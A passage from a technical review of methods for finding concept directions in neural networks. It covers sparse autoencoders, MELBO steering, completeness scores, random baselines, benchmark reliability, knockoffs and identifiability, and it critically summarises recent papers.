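| PCA | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

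The effect is small but fairly clear for contrasting prompts. The mean for these prompts stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the layer, the measure of change, the threshold or the source of the text, and when they repeated the test on five other models. The evidence for MELBO is much weaker, because its interval barely excludes 2 and overlaps the interval for random differences.

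Random differences are the most useful control because they follow the data but should not stand for a concept. They are built like the directions from contrasting prompts, but from unrelated texts. Their exponent is still close to 2, so following the data is not enough to give a direction an unusual exponent. The control is imperfect because its texts come from the web, whereas the contrasting prompts were purpose-written and include translations and computer code.

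The exponent p matters because it limits which directions a network can favour. It doesn't measure the size of an effect, because the equation divides by each direction's own angle. With p = 2, the response depends on a formula of the form vᵀAv, like the variance score. Such a formula has at most as many separate special directions as the space has dimensions, and it can't favour every feature over every mixture. If two perpendicular features have scores of 9 and 1, an even mixture scores 5, more than the second feature. A network that favours all its feature directions under superposition therefore needs an exponent above 2.

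Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked the method on a toy network whose features they knew. The network removes noise from inputs in which two features are active, and it has 4, 8 or 16 times as many features as its 1,024 neurons. In one example with 8,192 features, steps along two single features reached the threshold at lengths of about 4.1 and 4.3. An even mixture of the two needed a length of 4.70, and random directions typically needed 5.93. Across the three sizes, the exponent for true features was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to 2 as the directions rotated towards random ones.

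In the toy network, the exponent had already fallen to between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions whose cosine with the true features was about 0.8. The values around 2.3 in language models could therefore come from directions that only approximate the models' real features. The toy network is a good check of the measurement, but it is too different from a language model to provide much evidence about what language models do. Its connections are random, only two scaling factors are fitted, and its neurons use tanh³, which is almost zero for small inputs.

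In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for concepts by looking for directions with a high exponent p. They found directions that met this criterion but did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

### Steps to where real inputs never go

A search for large effects may push activations to values that no real input produces. The network's response to those values might show what someone could make it do, but not how it handles ordinary inputs. A commenter on Mack and Turner's post compares this to explaining a computer program's output, which requires only the code that ran, not code that would run if someone altered the program's memory.

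Another commenter suggests limiting the search to likely activations by measuring steps in standard deviations. The search would then fix θᵀΣ⁻¹θ instead of θᵀθ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. If activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, a step of length 1 is 0.1 standard deviations along the first and 10 along the second. The ordinary search allows equally long steps in both directions, but the new limit would allow steps 100 times as long along the first as along the second.

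This limit would rule out some extreme steps, but it would also penalise rare concepts, because adding one at full strength can be a step of many standard deviations. Language models could also treat some of the activations it allows differently from real ones, as they can with covariance-matched draws.

Another check is to look for an input that has the same effect as the step. One commenter on the post suggests searching for text that produces a similar activation, but another replies that a search over arbitrary tokens is so flexible that success would prove little. Doumanoglou and colleagues ran a related test on images, altering the pixels of photographs that contained a concept to strengthen the detector's response. In about 90 per cent of cases, the activations moved in a direction whose cosine similarity with the encoding direction was above 0.7. So there are images that produce approximately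 the right change, but they look artificial.

Voynov and Babenko tested their directions against real pictures. They trained a classifier to tell whether a generated picture had moved forwards or backwards along a direction, and used it to sort real pictures into two groups. They then trained a new classifier on those groups and tested it on the generated pictures. The new classifier should do well if the direction changes something that also varies in real pictures. However, random directions scored 87 per cent on this test for handwritten digits, and people found only 6 per cent of them interpretable. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a direction matches a concept people can name.

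There is also some evidence that MELBO can find behaviours a model already has. According to a reply under the post, researchers trained a model to behave in particular ways in narrow situations, and MELBO recovered those behaviours without any information about what to look for. This shows that some large effects are real behaviours, but it doesn't show how many are.

In *Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack and Turner accept that their directions may play no part in how the model processes ordinary inputs. They want to know how a model might behave in unfamiliar situations, and SAE training does not reward learning a feature that is never active in the training data. Searching beyond the data is therefore an advantage for their purpose, but it is a serious problem when the goal is to explain how a network classifies zebras.

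The objection also applies to the exponent test, because rotating an activation preserves its length but can still move it away from the data. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the later layers might push unusual activations back towards typical ones without correcting errors in individual features. A rotation from "he" towards "she" might stay closer to real activations than a rotation towards a mixture of gender and programming language, and this alone could raise the exponent. The random-difference control doesn't rule this out, because an average of unrelated differences may not lead from one real activation to another.

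## Do found directions score better than random ones?

A search usually returns a set of directions, from the 25 clusters of ACE to the tens of thousands in an SAE. Researchers judge the set by how much of the network's behaviour it accounts for and how easily people can describe each direction. These scores are hard to interpret on their own, because random directions may score well on the same tests.

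### How much of the prediction do the directions hold?

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a score called completeness. They take the dot product of each part of an input, such as an image patch, with each direction, set low values to zero and rescale the rest. A small network g turns these numbers into an estimate of the activation, and the unchanged second half of the original network predicts a class from that estimate. The completeness of the set is

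η = (a_g − a_r) / (a_f − a_r),

where a_g is the highest accuracy that any g can reach, a_f is the original network's accuracy and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. If the network is right on 82 per cent of photographs, guessing on 10 per cent and the best g on 64 per cent, completeness is 0.54/0.72 = 0.75.

The coin-flip model described earlier outputs 1 when an odd number of its m inputs are 1. Completeness is 1 with all m inputs as concepts and falls to 0 if any one is left out. TCAV would miss these concepts because raising one input raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the other half. Every concept would therefore score 0.5, the same as a meaningless concept.

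Completeness can also guide the search for directions. Yeh and colleagues train the directions together with g to predict the right class, adding a reward for directions that lie close to their nearest patches and a penalty for directions that resemble one another. Without the reward and penalty, the search could return directions that preserve the predictions but that nobody can name. Yeh and colleagues note that a complete but incoherent set may mean the network relies on concepts people find hard to explain.

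Training g takes time. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that training is unnecessary for a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, because the best accuracy can be calculated from counts. Suppose 30 per cent of inputs have the concept, and the model predicts yes for 90 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the others. The best guess of the model's prediction is yes when the concept is present and no when it is absent, which is right for 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 69 per cent of inputs.

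Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, connect completeness with how well the directions rebuild the activation. They treat a discovery method as an encoder, which turns an activation into concept weights, and a decoder, which turns the weights back into an approximate activation. They then define three errors, each a root-mean-square average over inputs:

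- The reconstruction error is the distance between the activation and its approximation.
- The fidelity error is the difference between the network's outputs for the two.
- The completeness error is the smallest output error that any function of the concept weights could reach.

They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where L is the most by which the second half of the network can magnify a change in the activation. The first inequality holds because decoding the weights and running the result through the network is one way to predict the output from them, and the best way cannot be worse. The second follows from the definition of L. For a class score w · z, L is simply the length of w, so if w has length 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.5, the fidelity error is at most 1.

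Kůr and colleagues checked these limits on the image classifier ResNet-50, using PCA, NMF, k-means, an SAE and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its limit when the network was cut just before the final layer, and about a tenth at an earlier cut. The reconstruction errors lay mostly in directions that hardly affect the output, whereas L is based on the direction that affects it most. Replacing the decoder with functions trained directly to predict the output reduced the error by at most about 9 per cent.

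A good reconstruction therefore guarantees good completeness only if the error is small compared with 1/L. For example, if a class score depends on a single direction that carries 1 per cent of the variance, a set of directions can reconstruct the other 99 per cent and lose all the information that determines the score.

The inequalities hold for any encoder and decoder, whether or not the directions mean anything, and Kůr and colleagues say that meaning needs a separate evaluation. In a space of d dimensions, the dot products with any d linearly independent directions determine the activation exactly, and d directions drawn uniformly at random are practically certain to be independent. So 528 random directions would have a completeness error of zero at one grid position of the GoogLeNet layer. On a finite set of inputs, even one random direction would be enough if the function applied to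 the dot products were unrestricted, because nearly every input has a different dot product with that direction and a table could list the right output for each. Kůr and colleagues rule out such a table by fitting the function on some inputs and evaluating it on others. A completeness score is informative when a few found directions reach it and the same number of random ones do not.

### What removing a direction shows

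Removing a concept and measuring the change in the output gives evidence about the network rather than about the information in the activation, but it can mislead when concepts are tested one at a time. Suppose a class score is the larger of two concept weights, and both weights are 1. Removing either concept leaves the score at 1, so both look irrelevant, although removing both lowers it to 0. Adding either concept to an empty activation raises the score to 1, so by that test each appears to account for the whole score.

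Kůr and colleagues prove that this conflict disappears when the class score is a weighted sum of the concept weights plus a constant. Measuring a concept's contribution by adding it, by removing it or by multiplying its weight by the gradient then gives the same result, and the contributions add up to the reconstructed score. The proof covers most factorisations at the last layer before a linear output, but not earlier layers in general, or class probabilities.

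Yeh and colleagues deal with the conflict by giving each concept a ConceptSHAP score, which is the average amount it raises completeness when the concepts are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. In the coin-flip model, only the last concept added raises completeness, from 0 to 1. Each of the m concepts comes last in 1/m of the orders, so each scores 1/m and the scores add up to 1.

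A large change after removing a direction doesn't show that the direction stands for one concept. Any random directions removed for comparison should hold as much of the activation as the found direction, as in Graziani and colleagues' test.

### Descriptions and human judgement

SAEs have too many directions for people to examine, so researchers use language models instead. One model is given texts on which a direction is active and writes a short description. A second model uses only that description to predict which new texts the direction is active on. The score is usually the share of correct predictions on a test set where the direction is active on half the texts, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

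A direction can score well even if it is often inactive on examples of its concept. Suppose a direction described as "harmful requests" is active on only a third of harmful requests. The active test texts are all harmful requests, and the inactive ones come from random text, which rarely contains any, so the second model gets nearly all of them right.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this. They gave a language model 15 texts on which a direction was active, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the direction. The directions came from an SAE with about a million directions, trained on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 directions with a description score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those were active on at most a fifth.

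The new texts could have been poor imitations, so people who did not know their source judged 62 that had failed to activate their direction. They called 79 per cent of these indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of texts that did activate the direction. The 82 cases are only 6 per cent of the well-described directions, but the test covered just 2,061 of the 10,000 directions sampled, because it excluded those that were rarely active or did not respond to shortened texts. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew larger.

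Human tests have a similar gap, because a direction's top inputs can resemble one another even if the direction doesn't track that resemblance in other inputs. In BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that annotators saw patterns as often for random directions as for units, and that the patterns were about equally strong. The patterns fitted an average of 6.9 of the top ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for units, compared with 5.1 for random groups of sentences in which someone saw a pattern. The patterns also changed from one dataset to another. A description score can't detect this change if its test texts come from the same dataset as the examples.

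A better human test measures whether an explanation helps people predict what the network does. The 2022 review by Yeh and colleagues describes such a test in Kim and colleagues' caption experiment. Fifty people had to say which of two networks relied on the image and which on the caption. With heatmaps of important pixels, 52 per cent got it right, about as good as guessing, but with TCAV scores they almost always answered correctly. However, the researchers had picked the two relevant concepts beforehand, so the test provides little evidence about concepts found by a search.

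### An SAE test with known answers

The true concept directions in real networks are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 feature directions uniformly in 100 dimensions and made each activation by summing the active features, about 20 on average, each with a random strength. The SAEs' settings matched the data, with 3,200 directions and a target of 20 active ones.

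They tried four types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active directions. TopK keeps a fixed number of directions active for each input. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each direction. Matryoshka also trains smaller sets of directions nested inside the full one. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than predicting the mean activation.

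When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any SAE direction.

Features in real networks differ greatly in frequency, so a second version used frequencies from about 1 in 16 inputs to about 1 in 300,000. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

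The spread of feature frequencies explains much of the gap between the two measures. The most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all the times a feature is active, so an SAE that learns only those features captures more than half of what it needs to reconstruct. The same bias towards common concepts affects covariance-matched draws.

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial features are independent, unlike real ones, and argue that correlations would only make the features harder to recover. They ran the same SAEs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best. But their test may be harder than a real model in another respect, because it has only 5 dimensions for every active feature. The layer of Gemma-2-2B that they study next has 2,304 dimensions, or 7 to 29 for each direction their SAEs activate.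 Their result shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the right directions, but it doesn't measure what share of a language model's concepts SAEs miss.

### SAEs with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions in which some part stays random. Each SAE direction has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction.

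- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors keep their random starting values, and the encoder learns freely.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder vector may move, but its cosine with its random start must stay at 0.8 or more. The encoder learns freely here too.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors keep their random values, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from one SAE's training run. After 5 per cent of the training steps, the SAE's explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder vectors had hardly moved.

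They trained these SAEs on 500 million tokens, for two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with 32 times as many directions as dimensions. Besides reconstruction and description scores, they used two tests. Probing looks for the direction whose activity best predicts a label, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test. Editing swaps the weights of some directions between two inputs, for instance to change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, while keeping French as the language spoken there. The table gives average results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active directions.

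| Version | Random start | Explained variance | Probing, best direction | Probing, best five | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Uniform | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | Covariance-matched | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Uniform | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | Uniform | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues say that the restricted SAEs match trained ones on description scores (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing and editing scores come from different versions of the restricted SAE. The fully frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing and 0.66 on probing.

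"Match" is also too strong for the results as a whole. Across all layers and versions, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three training runs per version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random, because training can move each vector away from its random start until their cosine falls to 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of 73,728 random starts lying within 37 degrees of a given concept direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so a soft-frozen vector can't reach the concept. But a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36 per cent of the vector's squared length free to point elsewhere. If the start is perpendicular to the concept, the vector can reach a cosine of 0.6 with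 the concept, compared with the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with the concept, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

Both frozen-decoder versions still have a trained encoder, which alone determines when a direction is active. Description and probing scores depend only on when directions are active. High scores for these versions therefore show that an SAE can detect concepts while its decoder vectors are random or nearly so, but they don't show that random directions detect concepts. This weakens such scores as evidence for the decoder vectors, which are the ones researchers use for steering.

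The frozen encoder tests that, and it is the closest of the three to a search that draws directions uniformly at random. Only about 30 per cent of its directions had a description score above 0.7, whereas the average score for trained SAEs was 0.90. The description score therefore distinguishes random detectors from trained ones, but a search that kept the best 30 per cent of random directions would still return thousands of them.

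The frozen encoder did better on probing. Across the three layers and two types of SAE, its best direction achieved 60 to 80 per cent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the large number of random directions, since among tens of thousands some will line up with almost any label by chance. Probing uses the labels to find those directions, so someone searching the same set without examples would have no way of knowing which to pick.

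The editing test has a different weakness, because an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. The score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, and an edit that does nothing fails the first part and passes the second. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One of the Llama SAEs had learned nothing, with an explained variance of zero and probing no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. Only layer 12 of Gemma gives an informative comparison. There, the soft-frozen version scored about as well as the trained SAE, and the other two scored lower.

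Testing SAE directions one at a time may be unfair if they work in groups. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and steer them one at a time. They also point to probing with five directions, where the best restricted version was 3 to 8 per cent behind the trained SAE. They also compared trained and random directions visually on the image model CLIP. Some trained directions looked clearer than random ones at two layers, but many looked ambiguous at two others.

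The paper presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs. It offers no confirmed explanation of why random decoders do so well, and it does not test related methods such as transcoders, which predict a later activation instead of reconstructing their input.

### Uniform or covariance-matched starts?

The appendices also compare random starts drawn uniformly with those drawn to follow the data, one of the few direct tests of the two methods. These are the results for BatchTopK.

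| Layer | Frozen part | Explained variance, uniform | Explained variance, covariance-matched | Probing, uniform | Probing, covariance-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 | Decoder | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gemma, 19 | Decoder | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Llama, 16 | Decoder | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Gemma, 12 | Encoder | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Gemma, 19 | Encoder | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
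| Llama, 16 | Encoder | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Covariance-matched decoder vectors reconstructed the activations much better than uniform ones, as expected, since they lie where the activations vary. Covariance-matched encoder vectors did worse than uniform ones on both measures. JumpReLU SAEs had similar results, with two exceptions. The Llama run with a covariance-matched decoder failed, and the covariance-matched encoder had a slightly better probing score at layer 12.

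A likely reason is that covariance-matched encoder vectors lie largely along the same few high-variance directions, so many of them respond to the same inputs. Uniform draws are more varied. Matching the covariance may therefore be a disadvantage when looking for directions that detect different concepts, at least with 70,000 draws to choose from.

The main comparisons use the starting point that worked best for each restricted version. This is reasonable for a baseline that trained SAEs should beat, but it slightly favours the random parts.

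### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Small gaps between trained and random SAEs could reflect poor SAEs or poor tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection, from which Korznikov and colleagues also took several of their tests.

He first ran every test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any difference between runs was noise. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference between two single runs that a researcher can trust at the 95 per cent level.

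| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, best direction, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing, best direction, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Description score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 directions | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

By this standard, a probing gap of 0.03 on five datasets, like the one between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder, would be too small to trust from single runs. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise somewhat. A gap of 0.03 in description scores would be large enough to trust, if the noise is the same for their SAEs.

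Chanin then saved copies of SAEs during training and tested each one. Scores on two tests fell as training went on. Targeted probe perturbation removes the directions most important for recognising one class and checks whether other classes can still be recognised. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example where all doctors are men, and checks whether removing the directions for gender removes the bias. When these tests removed 500 directions, a barely trained SAE scored better than a fully trained one. Scores on spurious correlation removal sometimes fell during training even when the test removed ten directions, its usual number.

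He also compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each trained three times. On only 7 of 34 measures did the variants differ by more than chance differences between training runs. Four of those 7 measure reconstruction, and the other three are the editing test and two versions of the larger probing test. The rankings of these similar SAEs on different measures were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for SAEs of very different types.

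Besides being noisy, a test can give the same wrong answer every time, so Chanin also used artificial activations with 16,384 known features and compared the scores of 35 SAEs with how well each had recovered those features. Spurious correlation removal ranked the SAEs in the wrong order when it removed many directions. He recommends dropping both failing tests and considers probing on 113 datasets the most reliable.

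Description scores and editing both need real text or a real language model, so he could not check them against known features. Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen SAEs came closest to trained ones on these two tests, and nobody yet knows how well either test reflects the recovery of true features.

### Controlling false findings with knockoffs

Users can't tell from a score for a whole SAE which of its directions to trust. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tries to select such directions with a guaranteed limit on the false discovery rate (FDR), as Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure does using p-values. Enkhbayar looks for SAE directions related to whether a film review is positive or negative.

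The method gives every direction a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other directions as the original but no connection of its own to the labels. One classifier then receives both. For direction j, the statistic is

W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|,

where β_j is the classifier's weight for the original and β̃_j its weight for the knockoff. If the original has nothing to add about the labels, W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of directions with W_j at or below −t therefore estimates how many of those at or above t are false findings. The method picks the smallest t for which

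(1 + number with W_j ≤ −t) / (number with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the acceptable FDR.

Enkhbayar applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 directions for the small language model Pythia-70M. He kept the 512 directions with the highest average activity on 4,096 review sentences and set q to 0.1. The method selected 129 of them, with t = 0.158. At most 11 directions could have had a W_j of −0.158 or less, because the ratio had to stay below 0.1.

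The guarantee requires knockoffs that are statistically interchangeable with the originals. Enkhbayar draws them from a normal distribution with the same covariance. But SAE weights are never negative and usually zero, unlike draws from a normal distribution, so the guarantee holds only approximately. He acknowledges this in his summary, yet later writes that the method does not assume normality. He also writes that at most 10 per cent of the 129 findings are false, although the method limits only the average proportion of false findings over many repetitions.

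He concludes that about a quarter of the directions carry real information and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow. A direction may fail because it concerns something other than sentiment, such as the names of actors, because another direction already carries the same information, or because 4,096 sentences are too few. He also reads strongly negative values of W_j as a sign of misleading directions, but under this method irrelevant directions are expected to get negative values by chance. The selected directions' average W_j is 5.4 times the average magnitude among the rest. He presents this as evidence of a clear separation, but some gap is inevitable because the method selects directions with high W_j.

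A finding here means that a direction helps predict the labels when the other 511 are already available. Enkhbayar notes that this does not show what the direction represents or whether the model uses it. The method also needs labelled examples, so it can only confirm directions for a concept the user already has in mind. Its null is a variable unrelated to the labels, not a random direction. A direction drawn uniformly at random that happened to track sentiment, as some of the frozen encoder's directions probably would, could therefore pass the test as easily as a learned one.

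## Would a second search find the same directions?

Knockoffs can show which directions in one SAE help to predict a label, but not whether a second SAE would contain those directions. Two searches that draw directions uniformly at random will almost never find the same one, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Clustering, factorisation and SAEs compute their directions from the data, so two runs could agree. The directions are identifiable if only one set fits both the data and the method's assumptions.

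### Why unlabelled data can leave a tie

Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and the network stores the brightness of an object along the x axis and its roundness along the y axis. Across photographs, the two are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The density of an activation (x, y) is then

(1/2π) exp(−(x² + y²)/2),

which depends only on its distance from the origin. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are a = (x + y)/√2 and b = (y − x)/√2. Both have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so they are also independent and normal. One new axis runs from dark and angular to bright and round, and the other from bright and angular to dark and round. This pair describes the activations exactly as well as brightness and roundness do, and so does every other rotation.

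More photographs don't help determine the directions, because the distribution of activations is the same after any rotation. The directions found by a method that uses only unlabelled activations must therefore depend on something else, such as its random starting point.

Unequal variances can distinguish the original axes from rotated ones. If brightness has variance 4, the covariance of a and b is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, and only the original axes give uncorrelated coordinates. PCA will find them, but only because it assumes that the directions are perpendicular. If the network stores two equally variable, uncorrelated features along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), PCA returns the directions of the sum and difference of these vectors, and each mixes the two features.

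When values aren't normally distributed, their distribution can distinguish the original directions from rotated ones. Suppose brightness and roundness are independent, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each example has one coordinate equal to 0 and the other equal to 1.41 or −1.41. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because when one is 0, the other is not. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions that give independent coordinates, so it rejects the rotated axes.

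Sparsity works in a similar way. If each feature is zero in 90 per cent of photographs, an activation has 0.2 non-zero coordinates on average along the original axes. After the turn, it has about 0.38, because both coordinates are now non-zero in almost every photograph with one active feature. An SAE therefore favours the original axes. However, it learns by making many small adjustments from a random start, so two runs can still reach different solutions even when one solution is best.

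### What a guarantee requires

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, work out conditions under which a search must find the true directions. They assume that K components, such as a bird's wing colour and beak length, generate each image. The network's activation is e = Dz, where z lists the strengths of the K components and D is an invertible K × K matrix. The activation space must therefore have as many dimensions as there are components, which rules out superposition. A method returns K directions as the rows of a matrix M, and it identifies the components if Me always equals z, apart from the order and scale of the entries.

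| Method | Condition on the components | Condition on the network or images |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Perpendicular directions |
| ICA | Independent, at most one of them normal | Any invertible D |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | None | Components affect separate pixels |
| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | None | Components have perpendicular effects on the pixels, in proportions that change between images |

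DMA and IMA are new methods that use the gradients of the network's features with respect to the pixels. Suppose an image has two pixels, and brightness depends only on the first and roundness only on the second. The gradients of brightness and roundness are then (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating these features by 45 degrees gives two new features with gradients (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). DMA rejects the new features because each depends on both pixels, and it does so even if brightness and roundness are normally distributed or correlated.

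IMA only requires perpendicular gradients, and the turned pair has them too. A second image can rule out that pair. If the original gradients there are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the turned ones are (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71), which are not perpendicular because their dot product is −1.5. IMA therefore needs two images between which the components' effects change by different factors.

Both methods also assume that the network responds only to image changes that the components could have caused. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images and networks rarely meet these conditions exactly.

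They first tested the theory on artificial images that met the conditions of one method and broke those of the other. Each method recovered the components perfectly on the images that met its conditions and failed on the rest. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on pictures of simple 3D shapes with six known components, two of which were correlated. Across 12 combinations of autoencoder and correlated pair, DMA scored between 0.51 and 0.75, where 1 means each direction matches exactly one component. It beat the autoencoder's own axes in 11 of the 12, while PCA did worse than those axes in all 12.

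The results were weaker on a small image classifier. ICA scored 0.65 when the components were uncorrelated, compared with 0.37 for DMA. When two colours were fairly strongly correlated, DMA scored higher, at 0.39 to 0.31. The classes depended on only four of the six components, so the network may not have kept the other two in a form that any method could recover. On a bird classifier with 512 dimensions, DMA found a direction running from black birds to white ones, but nobody knows the true components there.

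### Different steering vectors with the same effect

A search that scores directions by their effect on the network can also produce ties. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that a model's outputs aren't enough to identify a unique steering vector. For a small step αv, the change in the logits is approximately αJv, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have approximately the same effect. In a two-dimensional layer where only the first coordinate affects the output, (1, 0), (1, 5) and (1, −20) all have the same effect.

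The algebra is correct, but it depends on more than the paper's stated assumptions. J has tens of thousands of rows and only a few thousand columns, so there may be no direction that it sends exactly to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many directions have almost no effect, which makes the vectors nearly equivalent at best. J also changes with each prompt, so v₀ would need to have no effect on any prompt.

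They tried to estimate how many directions have no effect from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts. That covariance shows where activations vary, but not how the output responds to changes in them. With one activation per prompt, the 200 activations also can vary along at most 199 directions, in a space of 2,048 or 4,096 dimensions. They acknowledge that they did not check their estimate against J.

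In the main experiment, researchers steered a Llama and a Qwen model towards traits such as formality and politeness, then added a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector. Classifiers rated the text almost the same with and without the random vector, with an average difference of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. In another test, two sentiment vectors for Llama had a cosine of −0.54, yet ratings of the text steered with each differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The vectors could be equivalent, or neither may have changed the sentiment much.

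Measured by the logits, however, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector had 54 to 105 per cent as much effect as steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that the resulting shift was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the distance between the logits under the steering vector and under a random vector of equal length. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a step 1.41 times as long as adding the perpendicular one, so a model that responded equally in all directions would give a ratio of about 0.71.

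The experiments therefore support the narrower claim that many vectors can have a similar effect on one trait. The 800 perpendicular vectors that made a model write code suggest the same. Fixing the vector's length, as MELBO does, removes the ambiguity in the linear case, because any component with no effect uses up some of that length. But the result then depends on how one measures length, and the direction with the most effect per unit of length may not be the direction the network uses to store the concept.

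### How often do SAE runs agree?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 directions each on one layer of Pythia-160M. The two runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

They compared the two SAEs by pairing every direction in one with a different direction in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. A direction counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their directions. Two SAEs with 131,000 directions, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Both figures are far above chance.

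Agreement fell when the SAEs had more directions or used more of them at a time, and it rose with longer training. Agreement was higher among SAEs trained with a penalty on how strongly their directions are active than among SAEs that keep a fixed number of directions active.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same matching rule to compare SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B.

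| Training tokens | Same partner, ReLU | Shared, ReLU | Same partner, BatchTopK | Shared, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% | 83.5% | 28.9% |

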